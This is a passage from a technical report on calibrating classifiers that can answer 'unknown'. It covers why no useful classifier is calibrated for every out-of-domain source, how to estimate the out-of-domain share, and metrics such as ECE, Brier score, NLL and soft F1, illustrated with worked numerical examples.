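| 1.8 | 0.75 | 0.32 |

The odds correction converts one column into the other. Moving between rows requires knowing the new out-of-domain density.

### No useful classifier is calibrated for every out-of-domain source

If the developer knows π exactly but the out-of-domain distribution could be anything, only a useless classifier is certain to be calibrated. The argument below follows from the definition of yes/no calibration and is not a published theorem.

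For example, if a test set has 1,000 inputs and π = 0.1, 900 inputs show animals and 100 show other objects. The classifier assigns only two different probabilities to "unknown", and both match the observed frequencies.

| Reported probability of "unknown" | Animals | Other objects | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 784 | 16 | 0.02 |
| 0.42 | 116 | 84 | 0.42 |

Now replace the 100 objects with others that all resemble clear photographs of animals, so that the classifier gives each of them 0.02. The frequency of "unknown" in the first row rises to 100/884, or 0.11, and in the second it falls to zero. The classifier and π are the same, but the calibration is gone. The same can happen to any classifier whose "unknown" probability q varies:

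1. If q is calibrated, its mean over the whole mixture equals π.
2. The in-domain data and the classifier fix the in-domain part of that mean. The mean of q on out-of-domain data must then equal one particular number, which is 0.356 in the example.
3. Suppose q takes two different values, a and b, on in-domain data. One possible out-of-domain source produces only inputs with q = a, and another produces only inputs with q = b. The out-of-domain mean is a for one source and b for the other, so at least one of them misses the required number.
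4. Only a constant q survives, and by step 1 the constant is π. It is calibrated for every out-of-domain source, but it gives a cow and a screwdriver the same probability.

Collecting more in-domain data would not help, since the argument holds even if the developer knows the in-domain distribution completely.

It is fair to object that step 3 allows sources that will never occur, since screwdrivers don't look like cows. Suppose a known region contains 95% of in-domain inputs and no out-of-domain ones. The classifier can output 0 inside the region and a single value outside it, π / (π + (1 − π) · 0.05), which is 0.69 when π = 0.1. This is calibrated for every out-of-domain source with no inputs in the region. If the region contained all in-domain inputs, the outside value would be 1 and the classifier would be perfect. A guarantee therefore requires the developer to rule out some out-of-domain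 distributions, and it is only as reliable as the reasons for ruling them out.

### When out-of-domain detection can be learned

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives impossibility results for a related question, whether a learner that sees only in-domain examples can learn to detect out-of-domain ones. Detection counts as learnable if, with enough examples, the learner's expected loss approaches the lowest achievable loss on every mixture in a given family.

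If the in-domain and out-of-domain sources overlap, no single classifier can achieve the lowest loss at every out-of-domain share π. Any fixed classifier's loss on the mixture is (1 − π) times its in-domain loss plus π times its out-of-domain loss, which is a straight line in π. But for inputs that could come from either source, the best label switches from a species to "unknown" as π grows, so the lowest achievable loss follows a bent line. A learner with no information about π has to choose one classifier, whose straight line can't match the bent one everywhere. Fang and colleagues use this to prove that out-of-domain detection is not learnable, for any non-trivial set of classifiers, when the distributions can be anything.

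Out-of-domain detection can fail even when the in-domain and out-of-domain distributions don't overlap. Fang and colleagues show this for sets of classifiers with limited flexibility, and *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, by Garov and Chaudhuri, extends the result to sets with unlimited flexibility. Their result holds even if the learner can use as many examples as the particular distribution requires. Detection can fail because infinitely many pairs of non-overlapping distributions fit any finite set of training photographs.

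Stronger assumptions make detection learnable. If every out-of-domain input lies more than some known distance from all in-domain inputs, the learner can accept any input within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. This rule never accepts an out-of-domain input, and it rejects fewer in-domain inputs as the training set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri also give a method for non-overlapping sources when one of them has a smoothly changing density. They suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have properties like these.

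The theorems are about choosing labels and the derivation is about probabilities, so neither implies the other. The closest link is a condition Fang and colleagues call compatibility, which requires a single classifier to come close to the lowest loss on the in-domain data and on every permitted out-of-domain source. They prove that when only finitely many in-domain distributions are possible, detection is learnable if and only if this condition holds. The derivation also requires one classifier to work for all the permitted sources at once.

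If perfect separation is possible, the right probabilities do not depend on the share π, and Garov and Chaudhuri prove that knowing π in advance does not affect learnability either.

### Near and far data as stand-ins

Developers don't know the out-of-domain distribution, so they use test datasets in its place. Far out-of-domain data are unrelated to the task, such as noise or photographs of house numbers for a classifier of animals and vehicles. Near out-of-domain data come from new classes that resemble the known ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider near data probably harder and potentially more dangerous, citing a diagnosis system that confidently mistakes an unseen disease for a known one.

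For yes/no calibration, the classifier only has to assign each value of q as often on the test collections as on the real unfamiliar inputs. This is a much weaker requirement than making the collections resemble the deployment data in every respect, but a suite with both near and far data can easily fail it, because whoever built the suite chose how much of each to include.

In the example with 1,000 inputs, suppose that 40% of near objects and 4% of far objects receive the low value, 0.02. A suite with one near object for every two far ones then produces the 16 and 84 in the table, and the classifier appears perfectly calibrated. If the deployment data have a different ratio of near to far objects, these counts change and the classifier is miscalibrated, even with π still at 0.1.

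| Out-of-domain data in deployment | Frequency when it reports 0.02 | Frequency when it reports 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| All near | 0.049 | 0.34 |
| One third near (the suite) | 0.020 | 0.42 |
| All far | 0.005 | 0.45 |

If all the out-of-domain objects are near the domain, the classifier understates the risk by more than half on the inputs where its confidence is highest. An average over the suite would hide this, so it makes sense to report near and far data separately. Even these separate results do not bound performance on new data, because a new source could be harder than anything in the suite.

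A mismatch between training and test outliers also affects methods that learn from outliers. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, compared a rejection rule trained on outliers with rules that used only in-domain data. The trained rule was often the best when training and test outliers came from the same source, but it often did worse than the others when the sources differed. Narasimhan and colleagues think the likely cause is a poor estimate of the density ratio.

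### Estimating the share from deployment data

The unlabelled inputs that a deployed classifier collects contain some information about π, but they cannot determine it without further assumptions. This is because one can always move part of the in-domain distribution into the unknown class and leave the overall distribution unchanged, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*. If the true share is 0.1, the same inputs are equally consistent with a share of 0.55, in which half of the animals count as "unknown".

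The data do give a lower limit on π. The density of deployment inputs divided by the in-domain density equals 1 − π + π · g(x), which is never below 1 − π, so one minus the smallest value of this ratio is at most π. The limit equals π if g(x) gets arbitrarily close to zero, meaning that some photographs are almost certainly of a known animal.

Sanderson and Scott (2013), in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection*, build a consistent estimator on a condition of this kind, called irreducibility. They argue that the condition is reasonable in many real problems, such as recognizing handwritten digits, where some examples are so clear that they could not be any other digit. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, offer a more general condition for cases where irreducibility fails.

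The estimate is too low when the condition doesn't hold for the summary in use. In the example with 1,000 inputs, 80% of deployment inputs receive the low value, compared with 87.1% of animals. The ratio is 0.918, so the estimated share is 0.082 instead of 0.1. The error comes from the 16 objects that the classifier doesn't distinguish from clear animals.

Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, found that when there are many known classes, estimating each one's share separately and subtracting the total from 1 grossly underestimates the new class's share, because the errors accumulate. Their method estimates the relative shares of the known classes, reweights the training data to match, and then makes a single estimate of the new class's share.

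These estimators assume that each known class looks the same in deployment as in training. Covariate shift violates this assumption. If a dirty lens blurs a tenth of the cow photographs, nothing in the training data resembles them, so the estimator can count them as unknown. Its estimate of π is then too high, and the corrected classifier rejects more of the cows it should recognise.

Liu and colleagues instead assume a formula for how the densities of the classes, including the new one, differ from each other. This allows the new class to overlap with the known ones and yields confidence intervals for π. But it requires everything outside the K classes to follow the same formula, which is a strong assumption for a class that may contain both screwdrivers and unfamiliar animals.

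If an extended classifier already exists, the procedure of Saerens and colleagues is simpler. It starts from the old shares, corrects every prediction, averages the corrected predictions to get new shares, and repeats until the shares stop changing. They tested it on two artificial classes, with a network trained on equal numbers of each. The average estimate was 14.7% when the true share of one class was 10%, and 85.6% when it was 90%, even though the densities within the classes had not changed. *Open Set Label Shift with Test Time Out-of-Distribution Reference* (Ye, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2025) adapts this kind of procedure to an unknown class, using a separate classifier to tell in-domain from out-of-domain inputs.

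The procedure also needs good probabilities as input. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that it is guaranteed to find the true class shares only if the classifier is completely calibrated, and that a weaker form of calibration is not enough. Temperature scaling may not be enough either. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that temperature scaling left a systematic bias in the average class predictions, and that adding a correction for each class greatly reduced this bias.

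Starting with perfect calibration doesn't prevent errors when the out-of-domain source changes. If all the out-of-domain objects among the 1,000 inputs are near ones, the procedure estimates their share at 0.066, although the true share is still 0.1. It can't distinguish fewer unfamiliar objects from the same number that are harder to recognize as unfamiliar.

### Reporting results over a range of shares

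A developer who can't estimate π can at least test several values to show how much it matters. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks in its field fixed the share at 50%. It tested shares of 25%, 50% and 75% and found existing methods highly sensitive to the change. Those methods update the classifier on the incoming data, so the share affects the classifier itself.

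If the classifier is fixed, one can reweight the existing in-domain and out-of-domain results to any share of out-of-domain data without running a new test. The table shows this for the earlier two-value classifier, with its original objects and uncorrected probabilities. The last column is the average gap between the reported probability of "unknown" and its frequency.

| π | Frequency when it reports 0.02 | Frequency when it reports 0.42 | Average gap |
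|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.058 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.155 | 0.87 | 0.29 |

A classifier that is perfectly calibrated at π = 0.1 would show a gap of 0.29 on a test with equal numbers of animals and objects. The odds correction would remove the gap in every row, but only because all the rows use the same out-of-domain data. A sweep over π doesn't measure the effect of changing those data, so it is best to repeat the sweep separately for near and far data.

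The share of out-of-domain inputs, π, can also affect how well a rejection rule performs. Franc and colleagues show that the best rule under fixed limits on the acceptance rates for in-domain and out-of-domain inputs does not depend on π, but precision, the share of accepted inputs that are in-domain, does. A rule that accepts 95% of in-domain inputs and 60% of out-of-domain ones has a precision of 97% at π = 0.05 and 61% at π = 0.5.

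To help a user decide what to do with one photograph, it can be more useful to report the share at which the decision would change than a range of shares. For the input at the start of this section, where g(x) = 3, suppose that a user consults an expert whenever the probability of "unknown" exceeds 0.2. That happens once π exceeds 1/13, or about 7.7%. If the density ratio of 3 is right, the user only has to judge whether the true share is above or below 7.7%.

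## Metrics for mixed in-domain and out-of-domain data

After choosing the out-of-domain data and the share π, a developer still needs a metric for how well the K+1 probabilities fit that mixture. Lane reviews 82 major calibration metrics and estimates that researchers have proposed about ten new ones a year since 2017. He finds no single best metric and lists assessing out-of-distribution inputs as an open problem. Most of the metrics below were developed for ordinary classifiers, and some of their weaknesses matter much more when the data come from two sources.

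The out-of-domain share of a test set rarely matches the share π that the developer expects in use, but weights can correct for this. With n_in in-domain and n_out out-of-domain test inputs, each in-domain input gets the weight (1 − π) / n_in and each out-of-domain input gets π / n_out, so the weights wᵢ sum to 1. If the test set already has the expected share, every weight is 1/n, where n = n_in + n_out.

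### ECE on K+1 labels

For input i, let cᵢ be the confidence, and let aᵢ be 1 if the predicted label is correct and 0 if it is not. The predicted label may be "unknown". Then

ECE = Σₘ | Σ_{i in Bₘ} wᵢ · (cᵢ − aᵢ) |

With equal weights, this is equivalent to the ECE from the start of the report. Correct rejections can cancel wrong answers within a bin, as in the earlier example with 200 inputs, but errors can also cancel when the classifier rejects nothing. Suppose one bin holds 750 inputs, and the classifier names a species for each with a confidence of 0.6.

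| Source | Inputs | Correct | Accuracy | Gap from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 500 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Out-of-domain | 250 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Both | 750 | 450 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The pooled gap is zero, although the classifier is underconfident by 0.3 on the animals and overconfident by 0.6 on everything else. This is consistent with joint calibration if a third of the inputs at this confidence are out-of-domain in actual use, but the match depends on that share. With 500 out-of-domain inputs instead of 250, the accuracy would be only 0.45. The confidence also does not separate animals from other objects within this bin, which the pooled gap does not measure.

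Measuring calibration separately on each source reveals the problem but is too strict as a test, since even a classifier that is perfectly calibrated on the combined data usually shows gaps between confidence and accuracy on each source alone. A fairer test groups predictions using only what the classifier can compute from the photograph, such as its predicted label or the novelty score. If predictions with 0.6 confidence are right more often when the novelty score is low, the classifier could have used the score to give better probabilities.

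Lane describes one such metric, the proximity-informed ECE of Xiong and colleagues, which sorts inputs into bins by confidence and by average distance to their ten nearest neighbours. Xiong and colleagues found that confidence tends to be too high where data are sparse and too low where they are dense, so the two errors can cancel in an ordinary ECE. In the example with 750 inputs, the proximity-informed error would be (2/3) · 0.3 + (1/3) · 0.6 = 0.4 if distance separated the animals from the other objects perfectly. The drawbacks are that the metric needs the network's feature vectors and that the extra bins leave fewer inputs in each.

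Easy outliers can also improve the ECE without any change to the classifier. For example, a classifier might have an ECE of 0.10 on a test of 1,000 equally weighted inputs. Adding 1,000 images of pure noise, all of which it rejects with a confidence of 1, lowers the ECE to 0.05 because the new inputs contribute no error.

### ECE on purely out-of-domain data

Papers often report a separate ECE for each out-of-domain dataset. On such a dataset, assigning an input to any known class is wrong and rejecting it is right, so the error for each input depends only on whether the classifier rejects it and with what confidence.

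| Decision | Correct? | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Names a species with confidence c | Never | c |
| Rejects with confidence c | Always | 1 − c |

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz derive these values in an appendix. This ECE therefore rewards certain rejection and, as explained earlier, does not test joint calibration.

The reject-or-classify rule always rejects with a confidence of 1, so its rejections add nothing to the ECE on out-of-domain data. That ECE therefore equals the share of inputs the rule accepts times the mean confidence on those inputs. One can then calculate the mean confidence from the published figures for NINCO, a dataset of photographs that resemble ImageNet's.

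| Novelty score | Share of NINCO accepted | ECE on NINCO | Implied mean confidence when accepted | ECE on held-out ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit, with the sign reversed | 77.2% | 40.3% | 0.52 | 6.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 30.8% | 18.6% | 0.60 | 21.4% |

The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input lies from the nearest class in the network's feature space. Its ECE on NINCO is less than half that of the logit score, but only because it rejects inputs more often. It assigns higher confidence to the wrong answers it does give. On held-out ImageNet photographs, its ECE is more than three times that of the logit score.

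The opposite distortion occurs on purely in-domain data, where every rejection is wrong. A rejection with a confidence of 1 has an error of 1. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz set the threshold to reject 5% of in-domain validation photographs, so rejections with a confidence of 1 could account for about 5 of the 6.2 percentage points in the first row.

The definition of ECE that Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz print differs from the usual one. It draws a confidence level p uniformly between 0 and 1 and averages

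| P(correct | confidence = p) − p |

over those draws. The usual ECE averages the same gap over the levels that the classifier actually reports. Suppose that 90% of predictions have a confidence above 0.9 and a gap of 0.01, and the other 10% are spread over the lower levels with a gap of 0.30. The usual ECE is 0.9 · 0.01 + 0.1 · 0.30 = 0.039. The uniform version gives the lower levels 90% of the weight, and the result is 0.271.

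The uniform version causes stranger problems on mixed data. If a classifier accepted every out-of-domain input, its accuracy would be zero at every confidence level, so its calibration error would be the average of p over a uniform draw, which is 0.5 however confident the classifier was. Rejections with a confidence of exactly 1 would not count, because a uniform draw has zero probability of hitting a single point. Accuracy is also undefined at confidence levels that never occur. The printed definition is probably a slip, because the proofs in the same paper average over inputs, which amounts to the usual weighting. A reimplementation should draw p from the confidence levels that occur.

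### Root-mean-square and mean-absolute error

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, measured calibration on equal numbers of in-domain and out-of-domain inputs, with an ordinary K-class softmax, and counted every out-of-domain prediction as wrong. Their mean-absolute error (MAD) is the ordinary ECE with about 100 predictions in each bin, however wide a range of confidence that takes. Equal-width bins would leave some bins nearly empty, because confidences cluster. Their root-mean-square error (RMS) uses the same bins but squares the gaps. With equal weights, it is

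RMS = √( Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · (acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ))² )

RMS calibration error penalises large gaps more heavily than MAD because it squares them. If a classifier has a gap of 0.05 on every prediction, both errors are 0.05. If another has a gap of 0.5 on a tenth of its predictions and none on the rest, its MAD is still 0.05, but its RMS is 0.16. A small group of accepted outliers can produce this pattern, so RMS is often more useful than MAD on mixed data.

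MAD and RMS calibration error can rank classifiers differently. After temperature scaling, a house-number classifier had a MAD of 10.9% and an RMS of 22.3%, while a CIFAR-100 classifier had 11.3% and 14.7%. The house-number classifier is slightly better by MAD but much worse by RMS because its calibration errors are less evenly spread.

Part of the measured calibration error arises because softmax confidence cannot fall below 1/K, where K is the number of classes. Hendrycks and colleagues rescaled each confidence c to (c − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K), which maps 1/K to 0. This lowered the RMS calibration error from 19.4% to 17.8% with ten classes, but only from 14.7% to 14.4% with a hundred.

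Equal-count bins can hide miscalibration when low confidences are rare, because the lowest bin then covers a wide range of confidences. Suppose this bin holds 50 predictions at 0.3, of which 60% are right, and 50 at 0.7, of which 40% are right. The bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, so it adds nothing to either error, although confidence and accuracy differ by 0.3 in each group. In the example with 750 inputs at a confidence of 0.6, both errors are zero, as is the ECE.

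### Class-wise error and the error of "unknown"

The class-wise error checks all K+1 probabilities, including those of labels that the classifier did not predict. For each label k, one sorts all the inputs into bins by their probability for k and compares the mean probability in each bin, p̄ₖ, with the frequency of the label, fₖ:

CWE = (1 / (K+1)) · Σₖ Σₘ (|Bₘₖ| / n) · |fₖ(Bₘₖ) − p̄ₖ(Bₘₖ)|

The class-wise error has a separate sum for each label, so an overestimate for cow cannot cancel an underestimate for camel. But averaging over many labels can make a large error on one of them look small. With 1,000 species, most probabilities are close to zero on most photographs, and so are most errors. If the probability of "unknown" had an average error of 0.3 and each species an average error of 0.0005, the class-wise error would be 0.0008.

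Lane describes two remedies. One leaves out all probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01, and its inventors recommend it when there are more than 100 classes. The other divides the sum of the squared class errors by the sum of the class errors, which gives badly calibrated classes more influence. In the example this raises the result from 0.0008 to 0.11. It is simpler, though, to report the "unknown" term by itself:

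UCE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |f(Bₘ) − q̄(Bₘ)|

where f is the frequency of out-of-domain inputs in a bin and q̄ is their mean predicted probability of "unknown", taken over all the inputs in that bin. This is the numerical counterpart of the yes/no check. It is zero for a classifier that always reports π, and it ignores confusion between species.

The error can also be misleading when outliers are rare. A classifier that always gives "unknown" a probability of zero has an error equal to π, the share of outliers. At π = 0.01 its error is only 0.01, even though it can never reject an input. The two-value classifier from the previous section can tell many objects from animals, but it had an average gap of 0.06 at the same share because its probabilities were set for π = 0.1. Readers need to see π next to the error to know that a classifier that never rejects anything would also score 0.01.

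### The Brier score and its decomposition

The Brier score compares the whole vector of probabilities with the correct label, one input at a time:

BS = Σᵢ wᵢ · Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

Here yᵢₖ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The score ranges from 0 to 2, and lower is better. Some authors, including Lane, also divide by the number of classes, so it is worth checking which version a paper uses.

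For a yes/no event, people usually keep only one squared term. If the event has a true probability r and the classifier reports p, the expected score is

r · (1 − p)² + (1 − r) · p² = (p − r)² + r · (1 − r)

The second term does not depend on p, so the expected score is lowest when p = r. A score with this property is called strictly proper. The ECE is not strictly proper, since a classifier can get an ECE of zero without using any information about the individual input.

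The Brier score of a yes/no event splits into three parts. For each value v that the classifier reports, let s_v be the share of inputs that receive it and f_v the frequency of the event among them, and let f be the overall frequency. Then BS = REL − RES + UNC, where

REL = Σ_v s_v · (v − f_v)²

RES = Σ_v s_v · (f_v − f)²

UNC = f · (1 − f)

Reliability (REL) is the squared calibration error. Resolution (RES), which some authors call sharpness, is larger when the classifier sorts inputs into groups with different outcome frequencies. Uncertainty (UNC) depends only on the data.

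This example uses the pool of 750 inputs to show how the parts work. It defines the event as the named species being correct, and compares the original classifier with two others that can distinguish the 500 animals from the 250 other objects.

| Reported probability | REL | RES | UNC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every input | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 for animals, 0 for other objects | 0 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
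| 1 for animals, 0 for other objects | 0.007 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.067 |

The classifiers in the first two rows are both perfectly calibrated on the pool and differ only in resolution. The third is overconfident about the animals, but its Brier score is still far better than the first one's. The Brier score is therefore a good measure of overall quality but a poor test of calibration, unless one also reports its components.

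The decomposition needs some approximation on real networks because, as Lane points out, a network rarely outputs the same probability twice. If every value occurs once, each f_v is 0 or 1, and REL equals the entire score. One therefore has to group similar predictions into bins or estimate the frequencies by smoothing. Jürgens and colleagues use a two-part version for whole vectors. The calibration part is the expected squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label frequencies given that prediction. The other part, the refinement loss, equals UNC − RES in the yes/no case.

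Brier scores are not comparable between test sets with different shares of out-of-domain data. If π is that share, the uncertainty term of the Brier score (UNC) for the event "unknown" is π(1 − π), which is 0.09 at π = 0.1 and 0.25 at π = 0.5. A classifier that always reports π gets these same scores, so a score of 0.08 is a slight improvement over it at π = 0.1 and a large one at π = 0.5.

The score does have a convenient property on mixtures, because it is a plain average over inputs:

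BS = (1 − π) · BS_in + π · BS_out

A reader can calculate the score for any mix of data by weighting the separate in-domain and out-of-domain scores by their shares of the inputs. The classifier that always reports 0.6 scores 0.18 in-domain and 0.36 out-of-domain, which gives 0.24 when a third of the inputs are out-of-domain. The same calculation with two separate ECEs gives only an upper limit on the ECE of the mix.

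In the formula, the out-of-domain data also have little effect when π is small. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, describe global calibration metrics in general as dominated by in-distribution data and insensitive to outliers. They tested six methods on artificial data with two classes. All six were reasonably well calibrated on the test sets, but none of the four based on deep learning consistently became more uncertain on inputs far from the training data, a failure that an average over the whole test set would not have revealed.

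### Negative log-likelihood

The negative log-likelihood is also strictly proper:

NLL = −Σᵢ wᵢ · log pᵢ(yᵢ)

where pᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. It too is an average over inputs and splits into a calibration part and a remainder. Jürgens and colleagues give the calibration part as the expected value of Σₖ fₖ · log(fₖ / pₖ), where fₖ is the true frequency of label k among inputs with that prediction. This compares the two probabilities by their ratio, so it matters a great deal whether an event with a frequency of 0.01 received a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001. The Brier score hardly notices the difference.

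The same sensitivity lets a few bad labels dominate the NLL. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 test inputs are clear photographs of cows that someone left in the out-of-domain collection. A good classifier might give "unknown" a probability of one in a million for each. Each photograph then has an NLL of 13.8, and together they raise the average by 0.14, which may be as much as all the other inputs contribute. They would raise the Brier score by only 0.02. A single input makes the NLL infinite if the classifier gives its recorded label a probability of zero, as hard rejection does to every species.

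It makes sense to inspect the inputs with the highest losses before trusting an NLL on mixed data, because they are either the classifier's worst mistakes or errors in the test set.

### The soft F1 score for rare errors

When errors are rare, a classifier can be very confident in all its predictions and still have a low calibration error. For example, suppose it accepts 1,000 inputs, each with a confidence of 0.98, and is wrong only on the 20 that are out-of-domain. It is right 98% of the time, so the ECE is zero, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong.

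Hendrycks and colleagues use the soft F1 score for such cases. Let dᵢ = 1 − cᵢ be the classifier's doubt about input i, and let eᵢ be 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

soft F1 = 2 · Σᵢ dᵢeᵢ / Σᵢ (dᵢ + eᵢ)

The score is 1 if the doubt is 1 on every error and 0 on every correct prediction. In the example, the doubt is 0.02 everywhere, so the numerator is 2 · 20 · 0.02 = 0.8 and the denominator is 20 + 20 = 40. The score is 0.02, which is correctly low because most of the doubt falls on correct predictions. Having many correct predictions cannot raise the score, since they add nothing to the numerator.

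But soft F1 doesn't measure calibration, and it rewards exaggeration. If the classifier in the example reported a confidence of zero for every input, its score would be 2 · 20 / (1,000 + 20) = 0.039, almost twice as high as before, even though its confidence would be off by 0.98 on average.

The best strategy under soft F1 is to push every confidence to 0 or 1. Differentiating the formula shows that, on a large test set, assigning more doubt to an input raises the expected score whenever the chance that its prediction is wrong exceeds half the current score. If the score is 0.6, an input with a 35% chance of being wrong should get a doubt of 1, and one with a 25% chance should get a doubt of 0. Soft F1 is therefore useful only alongside a proper scoring rule.

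### Estimating the error from a finite test set

All the binned errors are biased on small samples. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 1,500 predictions with confidences near 0.8, and we sort them into 15 bins of 100. The accuracy in each bin varies by chance, with a standard error of √(0.8 · 0.2 / 100) = 0.04. The absolute gap between accuracy and confidence averages about 0.8 standard errors, so the ECE will be about 0.03, although the true value is zero. With 10,000 predictions per bin, it would be about 0.003.

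Binning can make the expected calibration error (ECE) too low, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel, however large the test set is. Using more bins reduces this cancellation but leaves fewer predictions in each bin, and the added noise tends to make ECE too high. ECEs from test sets of different sizes are therefore hard to compare.

Lane reports simulations with a known true error, in which equal-count bins were less biased than equal-width ones. Even the better estimators needed at least 500 predictions to detect a calibration error of 10% reliably, and 10,000 to detect one of 2%. This is a serious limitation for mixed data, because a test of 10,000 inputs with π = 0.1 contains only 1,000 out-of-domain inputs, and the classifier may accept only a few hundred of those.

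One remedy for squared errors is the de-biased estimator, which subtracts an estimate of the sampling variance from the squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. If a bin of 100 predictions has a confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.75, the squared gap is 0.0025, of which about 0.0016 is the variance expected by chance. The remaining 0.0009 corresponds to a gap of 0.03 instead of 0.05. The result can be slightly negative when the classifier is well calibrated.

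Another method in Lane's review uses as many bins as possible while accuracy rises from each bin to the next. It performed well on ordinary classifiers, but the assumption that accuracy rises with confidence is doubtful on mixed in-domain and out-of-domain data. If a group of outliers receives a confidence near 0.9, accuracy may dip there, and the method would merge the bins that show the dip.

Kernel estimators replace the bins with a smooth curve. The estimated accuracy at confidence c is a weighted average over all predictions,

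â(c) = Σᵢ k((c − cᵢ) / h) · aᵢ / Σᵢ k((c − cᵢ) / h)

where the kernel k gives more weight to predictions with confidences close to c, and the bandwidth h sets how quickly that weight falls off. The calibration error is then the average of |â(cᵢ) − cᵢ|. A small change in one confidence no longer moves a prediction into another bin, so the estimate changes smoothly. Jürgens and colleagues prefer kernel-based estimators partly because they are differentiable and can cover the whole probability vector.

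However, a kernel estimator requires choosing a bandwidth instead of a number of bins, and the evidence on its accuracy conflicts. Lane cites one set of simulations in which a kernel estimator always outperformed binning, and another in which it was the most biased of four methods, possibly because its standard settings suited simpler data. A newer version called smooth ECE removes the need to choose a bandwidth by smoothing the errors cᵢ − aᵢ and setting the bandwidth equal to the resulting calibration error. Fifteen equal-count bins also did surprisingly well in a large comparison by Kängsepp and colleagues, so there is no strong reason to abandon binning.

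A reject-or-classify rule gives every rejection a confidence of exactly 1. Kernel smoothing would mix these rejections with inputs accepted at a confidence of 0.98 or 0.99, and the calibration errors of the two groups could cancel. Estimating the error separately for accepted and rejected inputs is safer.

A bootstrap can show how much an estimate depends on the particular test inputs. The ordinary version draws a new sample of the same size from the test set, with replacement, recalculates the metric and repeats this many times. On mixed data it is better to resample the two sources separately:

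1. Draw n_in inputs with replacement from the in-domain test data, and n_out from the out-of-domain data.
2. Apply the weights for the chosen π and calculate the metric.
3. Repeat a thousand times or more, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling the pool instead would also vary the out-of-domain share. In a test with 900 animals and 100 other objects, most samples would contain between about 81 and 119 of the other objects, although the developer had fixed that number at 100. If π is itself an estimate, the interval should include its uncertainty, and one can account for it by drawing a new value of π in each round.

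Bootstrapping the ECE keeps its small-sample bias and adds to it, because repeated inputs make the bins noisier. The interval therefore normally excludes zero even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. Consistency resampling, which Jürgens and colleagues build on, can test for perfect calibration. It resamples the predictions and draws a new label for each from the classifier's probabilities, which shows how large the error would be by chance if those probabilities were right. On mixed data, this assumes that the test set has the share π, because the predictions determine how many labels are drawn as "unknown".

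None of these intervals accounts for how the results would change with a different out-of-domain source. If the out-of-domain inputs come from several datasets, one can resample whole datasets, but with only four or five the interval will be very rough, and listing the result for each dataset is more informative.

### A minimum report

A single number can leave out a lot, so a report on joint calibration should include at least the share π, a description of both data sources, the pooled and separate errors, a proper score, and a measure of separation.

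AUROC is the usual measure of separation and does not depend on π, the share of out-of-domain inputs. When outliers are rare, the area under the precision-recall curve is also useful because it reflects how many of the rejected inputs are out-of-domain. Guessing gives an area of about π, so π has to be stated here too. Hendrycks and colleagues used one out-of-domain input for every five in-domain ones. On CIFAR-10, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 89.3% but a precision-recall area of 59.2%. They also report the share of in-domain inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of outliers. Other papers set the threshold to accept 95% of in-domain inputs and count the outliers that are also accepted, so a report should specify which of the two measures it uses.

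The two-value classifier from the previous section gives "unknown" a probability of either 0.02 or 0.42. A minimum report on that probability would look like this.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Share π | 0.10 |
| In-domain source | 900 animals from the known species |
| Out-of-domain source | 100 other objects, one third near and two thirds far |
| Pooled calibration error | 0.00 |
| Calibration error on animals alone | 0.07 |
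| Calibration error on other objects alone | 0.64 |
| Brier score | 0.064 (always reporting π would give 0.090) |
| Brier score on each source | 0.023 on animals, 0.436 on other objects |
| AUROC | 0.86 |

The classifier is far from perfect, even though its pooled calibration error is zero. Its error of 0.64 on the other objects means that it gives them an average "unknown" probability of only 0.36, and its Brier score is less than a third below that of a constant prediction. A reader who expects equal numbers of animals and other objects can also use the two separate Brier scores to calculate a score of 0.23 for that mix, barely better than the 0.25 of a constant prediction. A report on the full K+1 labels needs the same rows for confidence, with accepted and rejected inputs listed separately. Every result needs an uncertainty interval.

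## Why in-domain calibration does not guarantee reliable rejection

Many papers report only the in-domain calibration error, because developers seldom have out-of-domain data that match deployment. Even when this error is low, a rule that trusts the label when confidence is high and rejects the input when it is low can fail for two independent reasons. First, in-domain calibration does not constrain the classifier's outputs for inputs that never occur in-domain. Second, it does not require right and wrong answers to receive different confidences.

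### Two classifiers that agree on every in-domain input

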